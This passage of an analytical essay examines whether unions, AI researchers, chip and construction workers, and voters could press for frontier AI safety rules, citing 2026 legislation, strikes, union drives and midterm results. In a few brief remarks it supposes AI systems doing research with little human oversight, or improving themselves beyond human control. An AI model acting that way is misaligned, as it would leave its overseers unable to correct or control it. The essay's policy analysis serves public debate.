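The unions sponsored most of these bills and had something Newsom wanted, so they probably contributed a lot. But the main bill had also been narrowed. It now covers only discipline and firing (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026), whereas the version he vetoed also covered hiring and promotion. Newsom also wanted to contrast himself with President Trump, who had just announced a voluntary accord with technology companies. It's hard to say whether he would have signed the original bill if the unions had pushed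 harder.

The unions relied on endorsements to push for these laws and did not have to strike. They could still offer endorsements if employers no longer needed their members, as long as those members voted and somebody paid for the campaigning.

That September Newsom also signed a law requiring companies to assess the risks of AI chatbots before releasing them, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) mentions two more bills that encourage monitoring of AI models, and lists them separately from the labor bills. These measures are closer to frontier safety rules than the labor bills are. The unions seem to have used most of their influence over Newsom on workplace issues, while other people pushed for oversight of the models.

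### A deal for schools

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, has bargained with an AI company over terms that affect people who aren't its members. On September 8, 2026, it announced a national standard for AI in schools with Microsoft, after what AFT (2026) describes as months of intense negotiations.

Gecker (2026), in *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*, sets out the agreement's main terms. Microsoft can't use data from students or teachers to train AI, apart from a narrow exception for protecting students, and it can't sell the data or use it for advertising. It also can't offer students AI companions or features meant to make them emotionally dependent. The agreement is legally binding, and outside auditors will check that Microsoft complies. Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, reports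 that Microsoft will offer the same terms to every school district.

OpenAI and Anthropic said they were discussing similar agreements, but Google, which dominates educational technology in American schools, hadn't committed to one. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, told Gecker that schools might take the standard as a sign that they should use AI, even though it doesn't address whether AI belongs in classrooms.

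The AFT negotiated the terms, but school districts and parents also put pressure on Microsoft. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts, had just paused students' use of AI for a year. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* describes parents around the country campaigning against AI in schools, including a Brooklyn mother who began demanding a moratorium in 2025. Microsoft had good reason to fear losing customers, and may have seen an agreement with a teachers' union as a good way to reassure them.

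This is a more hopeful precedent for frontier AI than the Hollywood contracts. Many people also want binding commitments and outside audits for frontier models, and the main beneficiaries here are children rather than union members. But teachers see those children every day, and it is a bigger step to bargain on behalf of strangers against a disaster that may never happen.

### Money for displaced workers

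Some unions also want AI companies to pay for the jobs they eliminate. The presidents of the AFT and the Teamsters endorsed a bill from Senator Mark Kelly that would tax large technology companies and spend the money on training and a stronger safety net (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). This would help people who lose their jobs but wouldn't make AI models safer.

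### Keeping states free to regulate

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The AFL-CIO urged Congress to remove the ban. In its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*, Jody Calemine, the federation's head of government affairs, described nurses whose schedules depend on secret algorithms, performers whose likenesses companies copy, and warehouse workers monitored even in bathrooms.

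Nearly all of Calemine's examples are about work, but he also mentioned the danger to passengers of removing human drivers and operators. He also argued that nobody could predict what new harms AI would cause over the next ten years, an argument that applies at least as well to frontier AI as to scheduling software.

The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. The AFL-CIO's influence is hard to separate from that of the ban's other opponents, who included 40 state attorneys general, many Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians. The vote was so lopsided that the ban might well have failed without the unions.

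Its defeat left states free to regulate frontier developers. Two months later, California passed a law requiring the largest ones to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. By protecting workplace laws, the unions also helped keep states able to pass frontier safety rules.

The two goals can conflict. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years but require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names labor unions among the bill's critics, though this doesn't show that they opposed the audits. A safety group also thought the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*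 (2026). But Congress may well offer a similar trade again, and a union that cares mainly about state workplace laws could reasonably reject a bill that someone worried about catastrophe would accept.

### Asking for frontier safety rules

Unions had occasionally supported frontier safety rules before 2026. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test whether those models could cause mass casualties or other enormous damage. The union hadn't gone on strike for the bill, which Newsom vetoed.

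The AFT has since gone further than any other large American union. In September 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, wrote that warnings about AI agents wiping out humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction," according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. On December 1, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier AI that could cause a catastrophe, to last until there are enforceable, independently checked safeguards. She also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without people being able to keep control.

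This is a demand for frontier safety rules from the head of a union with 1.875 million members. It counts against the idea that unions will only care about AI in the workplace. Weingarten made the demand, and criticized what Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are building, even though the AFT works with all three to train teachers to use AI.

Weingarten also has reasons closer to her members' interests. The AFT had already asked financial regulators to investigate whether a collapse in AI investment could damage its members' pensions (AFT, 2026). In her December post, she connects that danger to the lack of strong regulation.

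The AFT called for a pause at the start of December, so it's too early to expect results. It's harder to say what the union would give up to get them. Asking for a pause requires little of its members, while a long strike would cost them wages, and many states don't allow teachers to strike. The union could make its endorsements depend on frontier safety, as California's unions did with workplace rules. It could also refuse to work with companies that don't accept outside testing. But losing some school business would probably cost a frontier developer much less than a pause, so the endorsements look more promising.

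### Australia's regulator

Australian unions can claim to have won a broader commitment from their government. On November 10, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that planned AI legislation would include mandatory protections and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, a statement from the country's main union federation, says unions had called for this since 2024. They had also argued that companies shouldn't be allowed to train frontier AI in Australia until the protections were in place.

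That last condition could become a frontier safety rule, depending on what the protections require, but most of the unions' examples are about jobs. Qantas announced the same day that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it used more AI. The unions also cited a breach of Medicare, the public health insurance system, as evidence that AI companies can't regulate themselves.

The unions' own statement isn't enough to show that their campaign changed the government's mind. Albanese's government had already banned children under 16 from social media, so it didn't need much persuading to regulate technology companies. But unions founded the Australian Labor Party, which he leads, and many still belong to it. Only about one in eight Australian employees is a union member, not much more than in the United States, yet American unions have no comparable position inside a governing party. The Australian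 unions' position in Labor is an example of institutional power, which can outlast the strength that created it.

### The unions that build data centers

Most American unions haven't followed Weingarten. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, argues that one of the main reasons is that the building trades (unions of electricians, plumbers, carpenters and similar workers) benefit greatly from data center construction. Spending on building data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Without data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier.

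This matters a great deal to construction workers, whose jobs end when a building is finished. In Northern Virginia, Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. In March, North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI. In April, it announced a labor agreement for a data center campus in Michigan that is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program with Oracle.

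The building trades do make demands, such as the bill NABTU (2026) supported in January to protect workers who build data centers, but they want the construction to go ahead. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* reports that state legislators introduced more than 300 bills to restrict data centers in 2026 and proposed banning new ones in 11 states. Construction unions have been among the leading opponents of moratoriums. Fortune (2026) reports that the unions answer complaints about water, noise and electricity bills more bluntly than technology executives usually do, and force Democrats to choose between them and progressives.

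Other unions publicly disagree. Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, argued in the New York Times in August that people who enjoy streaming movies and talking to chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the Guardian that unions should join together to oppose data centers because of the technology those centers make possible. AI may replace the office workers in Turner's union much sooner than it replaces electricians.

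The AFL-CIO has to keep both sides together. At its convention in June, delegates passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports speeches against software that monitors workers, digital copies of performers, biased algorithms and prices based on surveillance of customers. These are all workplace or consumer issues. Chrissy Lynch, who heads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, and other leaders rejected the moratorium on data centers proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

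Even Weingarten said over the summer that the AFT didn't support a national moratorium on data centers. Her later call for a pause is consistent with this, because a government could stop dangerous training without stopping construction of data centers, which also run hospital software and ordinary chatbots. But a pause would probably reduce demand for new data centers, so the building trades would have a financial reason to resist it. AI companies don't need to threaten construction workers' jobs, as in job blackmail, because they are offering new ones.

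Mills Rodrigo adds that many workers' savings depend on AI companies' share prices. That could make unions hesitate even if none of their members built data centers. The AFT's letter to regulators shows that the same dependence can make a union want more oversight.

### A union win that speeds AI up

The biggest recent test of the split was the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which passed the Senate 62 to 33 on November 19 and the House 249 to 176 on December 1. President Trump signed it two days later, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*.

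The act shortens federal environmental reviews of power plants, transmission lines, pipelines and data centers, and gives opponents less time to challenge approvals in court. It also requires data centers to pay for the transmission and other infrastructure that their electricity use requires (McIntosh, 2026, *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform*). Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it "very much a data center bill" because a lack of power is the biggest obstacle to building data centers, though AI isn't the act's main subject.

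The national AFL-CIO, the building trades unions and the Teamsters supported the act. The National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, opposed it, as did the flight attendants' and West Coast dockworkers' unions. Critics outside the unions were harsher. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called the act a "backdoor bailout" that would override some of the few ways local, state and tribal authorities can hold technology companies to account.

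Union support may have been important. Most Democrats voted against the act, but 46 in the House voted for it. If those 46 had voted no, it would have failed by 203 to 222. Some of them presumably wanted more clean energy or lower electricity bills anyway, and we can't tell from the vote counts how many were responding to unions. Still, Democrats rely heavily on union endorsements, so the AFL-CIO's support must have made the act easier for them to vote for.

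## Which workers could still stop or slow the building of advanced AI?

Building frontier AI takes people who design and train the models, people who make the chips, and people who build and power the data centers. Any of these groups could keep a lot of leverage until machines could replace it, even if most other workers were unemployable. The national unemployment rate is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone could still slow AI down.

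### Researchers and engineers at AI companies

If the staff of a leading AI company stopped work, development of its next model would slow or stop. Customers might not notice much at first, because models already running would mostly keep running.

Google's employees used this kind of leverage in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands signed a petition and several resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Giving in was fairly cheap because the contract, Google had told its staff, was worth only about $9 million. The Pentagon continued the program with other companies, including Palantir, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

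OpenAI's employees showed much greater power in November 2023, but they used it to bring back their chief executive, Sam Altman. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company had fired him, saying he hadn't been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He was back within five days of being fired, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board.

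The letter weakened a board that was supposed to be able to put safety ahead of profit. It wasn't a vote against safety, though, since the board hadn't fired Altman over a particular safety dispute. The employees also had money at stake, because the turmoil endangered a planned sale of their shares.

A strike for safety would be harder to win. Nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the letter, and they could threaten to do the same work elsewhere. People who want the work to stop can't make that threat. If only a fifth of a company's researchers went on strike, the rest could carry on, and if all its staff did, its rivals could overtake it. This is why the forum essay on unions for AI safety proposes a union covering several companies.

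In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a frontier AI safety testing bill that he later vetoed, but they didn't threaten to stop work.

More AI company employees may now be worried about safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes many employees who no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released. Some think the companies should stop training new models entirely. Employees also fear executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that costs it money.

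Complaining anonymously to a reporter does little harm to a company. These employees would have far more leverage if enough of them jointly threatened to stop work.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The most advanced attempt to organize workers at a frontier AI company, the union drive at Google DeepMind in the UK, is mainly about military uses of AI. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." More than 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had left them with less leverage than in 2018.

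In May, DeepMind workers in London asked Google to recognize two unions. Of the members of one union who voted, 98% backed the request, though there was no vote among DeepMind's staff as a whole. Nolan lists what they want:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of Google's promise on weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds

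The union said its campaign would include "research strikes," in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to let them hold a ballot covering about 1,000 people. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report, says the organizers hope staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will do the same.

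The last two demands could help with frontier safety. A researcher who thought a model was too dangerous to train could refuse to work on it, and an outside body might take up the issue. But according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), DeepMind argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which technologies its members work on. If DeepMind is right, its staff could win the ballot and still have no legal right to negotiate about safety.

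Staff may also find it hard to warn the public. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Sofia Liguori, an engineer who supported the union, resigned over DeepMind's current military contracts rather than fears of an AI catastrophe. She then revealed that researchers' contracts banned them from criticizing the company for life. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to change those clauses. If it does, her resignation will have made it easier for other staff to speak up about safety.

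Job security seems to attract more support than ethics. In July, Google employees delivered a petition with more than 4,500 signatures asking the company to offer voluntary departures before layoffs and to guarantee severance pay, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews (2026). That is over seven times as many as signed the letter about the Pentagon, though signing a petition about severance is probably less risky than criticizing a military contract.

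Tech workers have little experience of organizing. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union. British law may help a little. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that a new right of access for unions led Google to let one of them, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices.

### How long will AI companies need their researchers?

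AI companies are automating their own employees' work. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. A strike by everyone at DeepMind would presumably have stopped most of that work.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

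Faster progress could give researchers more leverage for now. If a company makes as much progress in one month as it used to make in two, it loses twice as much progress in a month-long strike. But that leverage could disappear quickly once AI can continue the research without them.

We can't tell from the 88% figure how close that is, because someone who approves a change in ten seconds may count the same as someone who spends a week on it. A company could also survive a strike with AI that was worse than its staff, as long as the AI could keep the research going until the strikers gave up.

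This is a particular problem for a strike over safety, because the company might respond by giving more of the research to the models the strikers think are out of control, with fewer people watching them.

DeepMind's organizers told Steinhorn they want a union before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers too. The West Coast dockworkers made their 1960 deal out of much the same concern about timing.

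### Memory chip workers

In May 2026, chip workers in South Korea came close to a strike that might have slowed AI development. Samsung Electronics' largest union planned to strike for 18 days. Samsung and SK hynix, another South Korean company, together make about two thirds of the world's memory chips, which AI data centers need in huge quantities.

The union wanted Samsung to spend 15% of its operating profit on bonuses and to stop capping them at half a year's salary. A one-day strike of more than 40,000 workers had already sharply reduced one night's output of made-to-order chips and also lowered memory production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung narrowly avoids 18-day chip strike after last-minute wage deal*. When about 6,500 Samsung workers struck in July 2024, the company said production continued as normal. Chip plants are so automated that a small strike may achieve very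 little.

By one estimate, a full stoppage would have cost the company about 1 trillion won a day, or 18 trillion won ($12 billion) over 18 days. With about 48,000 people on strike, each striker would have cost it roughly $14,000 a day, so they had a degree of structural power that few workers anywhere have.

It is less clear how much the strike would have slowed AI. An expert quoted by Newsday (2026) expected it to raise memory prices and delay investment in AI infrastructure abroad. But if Samsung makes a third of the world's memory, losing 18 days of its production would cut the annual supply by less than 2%, plus whatever is lost while its plants restart. AI companies could also outbid makers of phones and laptops for many of the remaining chips. A six-month strike at both Samsung and SK hynix would be much more serious, removing a third of the annual supply.

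The South Korean government was very unlikely to let that happen, because Samsung accounts for about a quarter of the country's exports. Officials threatened to use emergency powers to force a settlement, and a court ordered the union to keep enough people at work to prevent damage to the plants. The order suggests that a chip plant still can't safely run, or even stand idle, without people.

Samsung and the union reached a deal the day before the strike was due to begin. *Samsung shares soar as strike averted* (Shim and Yang, 2026) reports that Samsung will put about 10.5% of operating profit into special bonuses for its chip division. A memory worker with a salary of 80 million won could expect about 626 million won ($416,000) this year, mostly in shares. Nearly 74% of the union members who voted approved the deal, according to the German broadcaster DW.

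The dispute was entirely about who should get the profits from AI. Some workers still felt left out, and a smaller union representing consumer electronics staff went to court to try to block the deal. According to *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026), Samsung's largest union then lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority of the workforce. The union had been strong enough to win enormous bonuses, but many members apparently saw little reason to stay afterward.

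The law may also make it harder for chip workers to strike over AI safety. South Korea's labor ministry has since issued guidance that bonuses tied to a fixed share of profit can't be the subject of a labor dispute, as Kwon (2026) reports for the Korean outlet iNews24. If workers can't lawfully strike over profits, it would probably be even harder for them to strike lawfully over what customers do with the chips. West Virginia's miners won with an illegal strike in 1969, but they had a direct personal stake because they were trying to protect their own lungs.

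Samsung's workers also can't stop production of every kind of AI chip. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors that do the computing, and it has long operated without a union.

### Would people with shares go on strike?

The Korean disputes show that high pay doesn't always prevent strikes, so well-paid staff with shares in their company might still have reason to strike. Leaked transcripts suggest that Samsung had already offered its memory-chip workers bonuses worth about $477,000, and that the union refused because colleagues who made other kinds of chips would get far less.

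Workers who strike for safety could lose money even if they win, unlike workers who strike for bonuses. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million of her company's shares, and a pause in training would reduce their price by 20%. If she went on strike for a pause and won, she would lose $400,000 on top of her lost wages.

Samsung's new bonuses create a similar conflict. The company will pay them for at least ten years, but only if the chip division earns more than 200 trillion won a year through 2028 and 100 trillion won a year after that. Workers who helped slow the AI boom could lose bonuses worth several years' salary.

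Production workers at SK hynix voted down, by 25 votes, an offer to pay 60% of their bonuses in shares (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses*). In September, 57% voted to accept half in shares and half in cash (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). They wanted money they could spend, but receiving fewer shares than first offered also leaves them with somewhat less to lose if demand for AI chips falls.

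Wealth can also make a strike easier. Someone who has sold $2 million of shares can live without a salary for years, and Anthropic's staff may find it easier to sell now that the company has gone public. So I think owning shares does more to stop workers from wanting a safety strike than to stop them from sustaining one. A researcher who believed her company's next model might kill her family could easily decide that a strike was worth losing $400,000.

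### People who build and power data centers

Electricians, plumbers and other construction workers could delay new data centers by striking, but companies could continue training models in existing ones. The effect of a strike would build up over months or years, as companies went without the extra computing capacity they had planned.

The building trades are much better organized than AI researchers, but only about a tenth of American construction workers belong to a union. Developers could hire non-union contractors or build elsewhere, though a shortage of skilled electricians would make this harder. So far, construction unions have mostly used their political influence to get data centers built.

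Power workers could disrupt data centers that are already running, but they would have trouble cutting off a data center without also endangering hospitals and homes. Managers can also often keep the electricity on without them. When Con Edison, New York's electricity company, locked out more than 8,000 workers in a contract dispute in July 2012, managers and other staff ran the system for nearly four weeks.

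Robots will probably take longer to replace electricians than factory workers, because every building site is different and much of the work happens in awkward places. Companies can partly avoid this problem by assembling sections of a data center in a factory. Some factory workers are already bargaining over robots. The union at Hyundai Motor said that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement," according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). The Hyundai and Kia unions want job guarantees before the companies bring in Atlas, a humanoid robot.

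If AI learns to do research before robots learn to wire a building, AI researchers will lose their leverage before electricians do. Many AI researchers worry about catastrophe, while the electricians' unions want more construction. If AI had eliminated many other jobs by then, building data centers could be some of the best-paid work left, which would make electricians even less willing to stop.

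## Does job loss make the public more or less insistent on AI safety?

Job loss could make people want frontier safety rules more, while leaving them less able to demand those rules. Someone who loses her job to software has seen for herself that AI is powerful, and she may be angry at the company that built the software and the government that allowed it. If millions of people felt the same way, politicians could win elections by promising to regulate AI companies. Sterri and Skjelbred hope for something like this.

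But she also has rent to pay, and she may care much more about getting benefits or another job than about whether a company tests its models for the ability to design a pathogen. Politicians might then compete to offer people more money, and AI safety would become a lower priority.

Both could happen at once, because people can support a rule and still care more about ten other things.

### More votes, but for what?

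In elections, a change in the opinions of people who lose their jobs would probably matter more than a fall in their turnout. Suppose 60% of adults vote and they are evenly split on a frontier safety law. Then 40% of adults lose their jobs to AI, and turnout among them falls to 53%, about the drop that American surveys find after job loss. If their opinions don't change, the vote is still tied. If support among them rises by 10 percentage points, the law wins by about 54% to 46%, and if support falls by 10 points, it loses by the same margin.

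Job loss might also increase support for some safety measures much more than others. A pause in AI development could save jobs as well as reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so people could support it for either reason. An outside audit of a model wouldn't save anyone's job, except perhaps by delaying the model's release.

Some evidence suggests that people want to slow technology down. *Meeting the Coming Wave* cites several surveys in which people supported slowing technological change or protecting existing work, as well as helping those who lost out. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a poll by Transformer, a news site about AI policy, which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. But if the government replaced lost income, people who want a slowdown to protect their jobs might stop caring about it, unlike those who want it because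 AI might kill their families.

### Where anger about robots went

Earlier automation seems to have changed how people voted, but it mostly helped politicians who campaigned on other issues.

In *Political Machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared local labor markets across the United States and found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was significantly higher in places more exposed to industrial robots, even after accounting for other explanations such as foreign trade and offshoring. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots hadn't increased in the years just before the election.

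Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes out of about 14 million, so even a small effect could have decided them, as could many other things. Comparing places also can't show whether the people who changed their votes had lost work to robots themselves. They may have been neighbors who worried about what was happening to the town.

In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied individual voters in western Europe. They measured each voter's vulnerability by estimating what work someone with that background would probably have done, how easily machines could do that work, and how quickly the country was adopting robots. They didn't use current jobs because someone who had lost a factory job to a robot and now worked in a shop would have seemed safe. More vulnerable voters were more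 likely to support the radical right. They were also more likely to support the radical left, but that effect was much smaller.

GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* says that Trump built his coalition in 2016 by drawing on blue-collar anger at automation and globalization. But he offered tariffs and immigration controls rather than limits on robots. Europe's radical right has also campaigned mainly on immigration. So even if automation made these voters angry, they didn't get rules on automation.

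One possible explanation is that people blamed foreigners for job losses that machines had caused. If so, telling them about automation might change what they wanted from government. *No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang, 2019) tested this in three survey experiments with American workers. Information about automation convinced them that it threatened American jobs but didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

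Zhang's participants accepted that machines were a threat and still wanted the same policies as before. This is a problem for the idea that people will demand AI safety once they see what AI can do. However, reading about automation is very different from losing a job to it, and a few minutes of information can't shift opinion the way a long election campaign can. Support for welfare or immigration is also only indirect evidence about support for AI rules.

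AI may be easier to blame than robots were. Few voters in 2016 could have named a company that made industrial robots. Millions of people use AI models and know which companies make them, and some of those companies' leaders have warned that the technology could be catastrophic. That makes it easier for a politician to connect a lost job to a demand for safety rules for frontier AI. But a politician would still have to make that connection, and it might be easier to win support for tariffs, immigration controls or cash payments.

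### What politicians propose

Parliamentary speeches show which of these connections politicians have made so far. *Meeting the Coming Wave* collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A keyword search in many languages found 19,411 that might be about AI. A language model then identified 5,317 of these as being about AI and work, and recorded whether each speaker saw a threat or an opportunity and what they wanted to do about it.

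The model agreed with a human coder 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. It was somewhat less accurate at labeling proposals, but the differences it found are too large for this to matter much:

- 55.2% of the proposals were about investing in AI and helping people and companies adopt it.
- 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it.
- 20.6% were about training.
- 2.3% were about compensation, such as unemployment benefits, a basic income or shorter working hours.

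If the second hypothesis were right, and people who lose work ask for money rather than safety, we would expect much more talk of compensation than there was. But most of the people expected to lose out still had their jobs, and the study warns that visible job losses could make compensation more important. Politicians were already arguing over how AI should develop before large job losses arrived, and most wanted to speed it up.

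Speakers who described AI as a threat to work leaned strongly toward regulation. This modestly supports the first hypothesis, that fear for jobs leads to demands for rules, but it may just reflect ideology, since left-wing politicians tend to worry about workers and to like regulation. About nine in ten speeches from the radical left that took a clear position described AI as a threat. On the right, including the radical right, 80% to 86% described it as an opportunity, though about a third also mentioned a threat.

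The parties that gained most from workers' exposure to robots haven't taken up the threat from AI. They talk instead about national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind, which is an argument against slowing frontier AI. Parties in government were also more enthusiastic about AI than parties in opposition, so a party that won office by promising to restrict AI might become less keen to do so once it was responsible for economic growth.

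The regulation discussed in these speeches was mostly unrelated to catastrophic risk. The largest topic, at 36.1%, was protecting copyright and creative industries. Another 27.2% was about protecting jobs, and 13.0% was about matters such as human oversight and the use of algorithms to manage workers. Most of the rest was about regulating AI without discouraging innovation.

The study covered only speeches that connected AI to work, so we can't use it to tell whether politicians who talked about jobs talked less about catastrophe. These speeches were also rare, rising from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026.

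### The 2026 midterms

American politicians were talking much more about AI by the November 2026 midterm elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, says candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses from AI, electricity bills that people blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. It reports that Democrats won at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats.

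These issues are all close to people's daily lives, and none of them is catastrophic risk. There were exceptions. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Montana ad in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. But the Democratic Party's advice to campaigns in key House races focused on attacking Republicans who had supported $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers.

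How much voters cared depends on how pollsters asked:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Most important issue in deciding your vote (New York Times/Siena, open question) | Less than 0.5% said AI or data centers |
| Most important problem facing the country (Reuters/Ipsos) | 3% chose AI |
| How much AI and data centers mattered to your vote (NBC exit poll) | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |

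Gage (2026) reports the exit poll in *The AI factions*, and Hashim and colleagues report the other two. The results are compatible, because someone who voted mainly on the economy could also call AI a major factor, particularly if she thought it was raising her electricity bill or threatening her job. But the exit poll question combined AI and data centers, so we can't tell from the 56% how many voters cared about the safety of frontier models.

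A small group of voters can still influence politicians if its members care enough. Brad Carson, who leads a network of pro-safety campaign groups, argues that politicians win by bringing together voters with intense views, even when there are few of them. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Hashim and colleagues reasonably compare AI safety to guns and abortion, which aren't top issues for most voters, but people who vote on them alone can swing elections. In a close race, a candidate can't ignore even 1% of voters if they will switch sides over one issue.

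Campaigns acted as though AI mattered. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' ad spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centers.

The clearest votes were on local ballot measures about data centers, 40 of 41 of which went against the industry. Some banned new data centers, some paused construction and others added restrictions. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the election that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity.

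If that happened, it could slow frontier AI considerably, even though many people probably voted to restrict data centers because of noise, water or electricity bills. But public anger can slow AI without making the next model any safer. Developers could also build elsewhere, and less than a month later the outgoing Congress passed a law to speed up data center approvals. Or a company could give more of its existing computing power to frontier models and less to ordinary customers.

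### Campaign money

The AI industry had expected to have more money than its opponents. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage politicians from regulating AI. Its funders included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

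By October 2026, Leading the Future was struggling. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter. According to Gage, pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million on the elections, while groups that wanted more AI safety or opposed the power of AI companies spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, which Hashim says was the only competitive race it entered. Two of the opposing groups tried to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost.

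These records are weaker evidence of the groups' influence than they look, because in a landslide a group that mostly helps the winning party will seem effective even if its ads don't change any votes. The records could still affect what politicians do next. Hashim thinks members of Congress will be less afraid of the industry's money, which could change their decisions whether or not that money would have worked.

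Super PACs could also replace some of the leverage that unions would lose. They rely on large donations rather than dues from members' wages, so they could keep campaigning for AI safety even if most people were unemployable. But donors decide what the super PACs campaign for. If the donors lost interest, or the AI industry outspent them, unemployed voters couldn't do much about it.

### Did AI decide the election?

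Hashim thinks AI didn't decide people's votes, except on ballot measures and in some local races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. These views are closer than they sound if, as Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, AI added to concerns that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and a government that served the wealthy.

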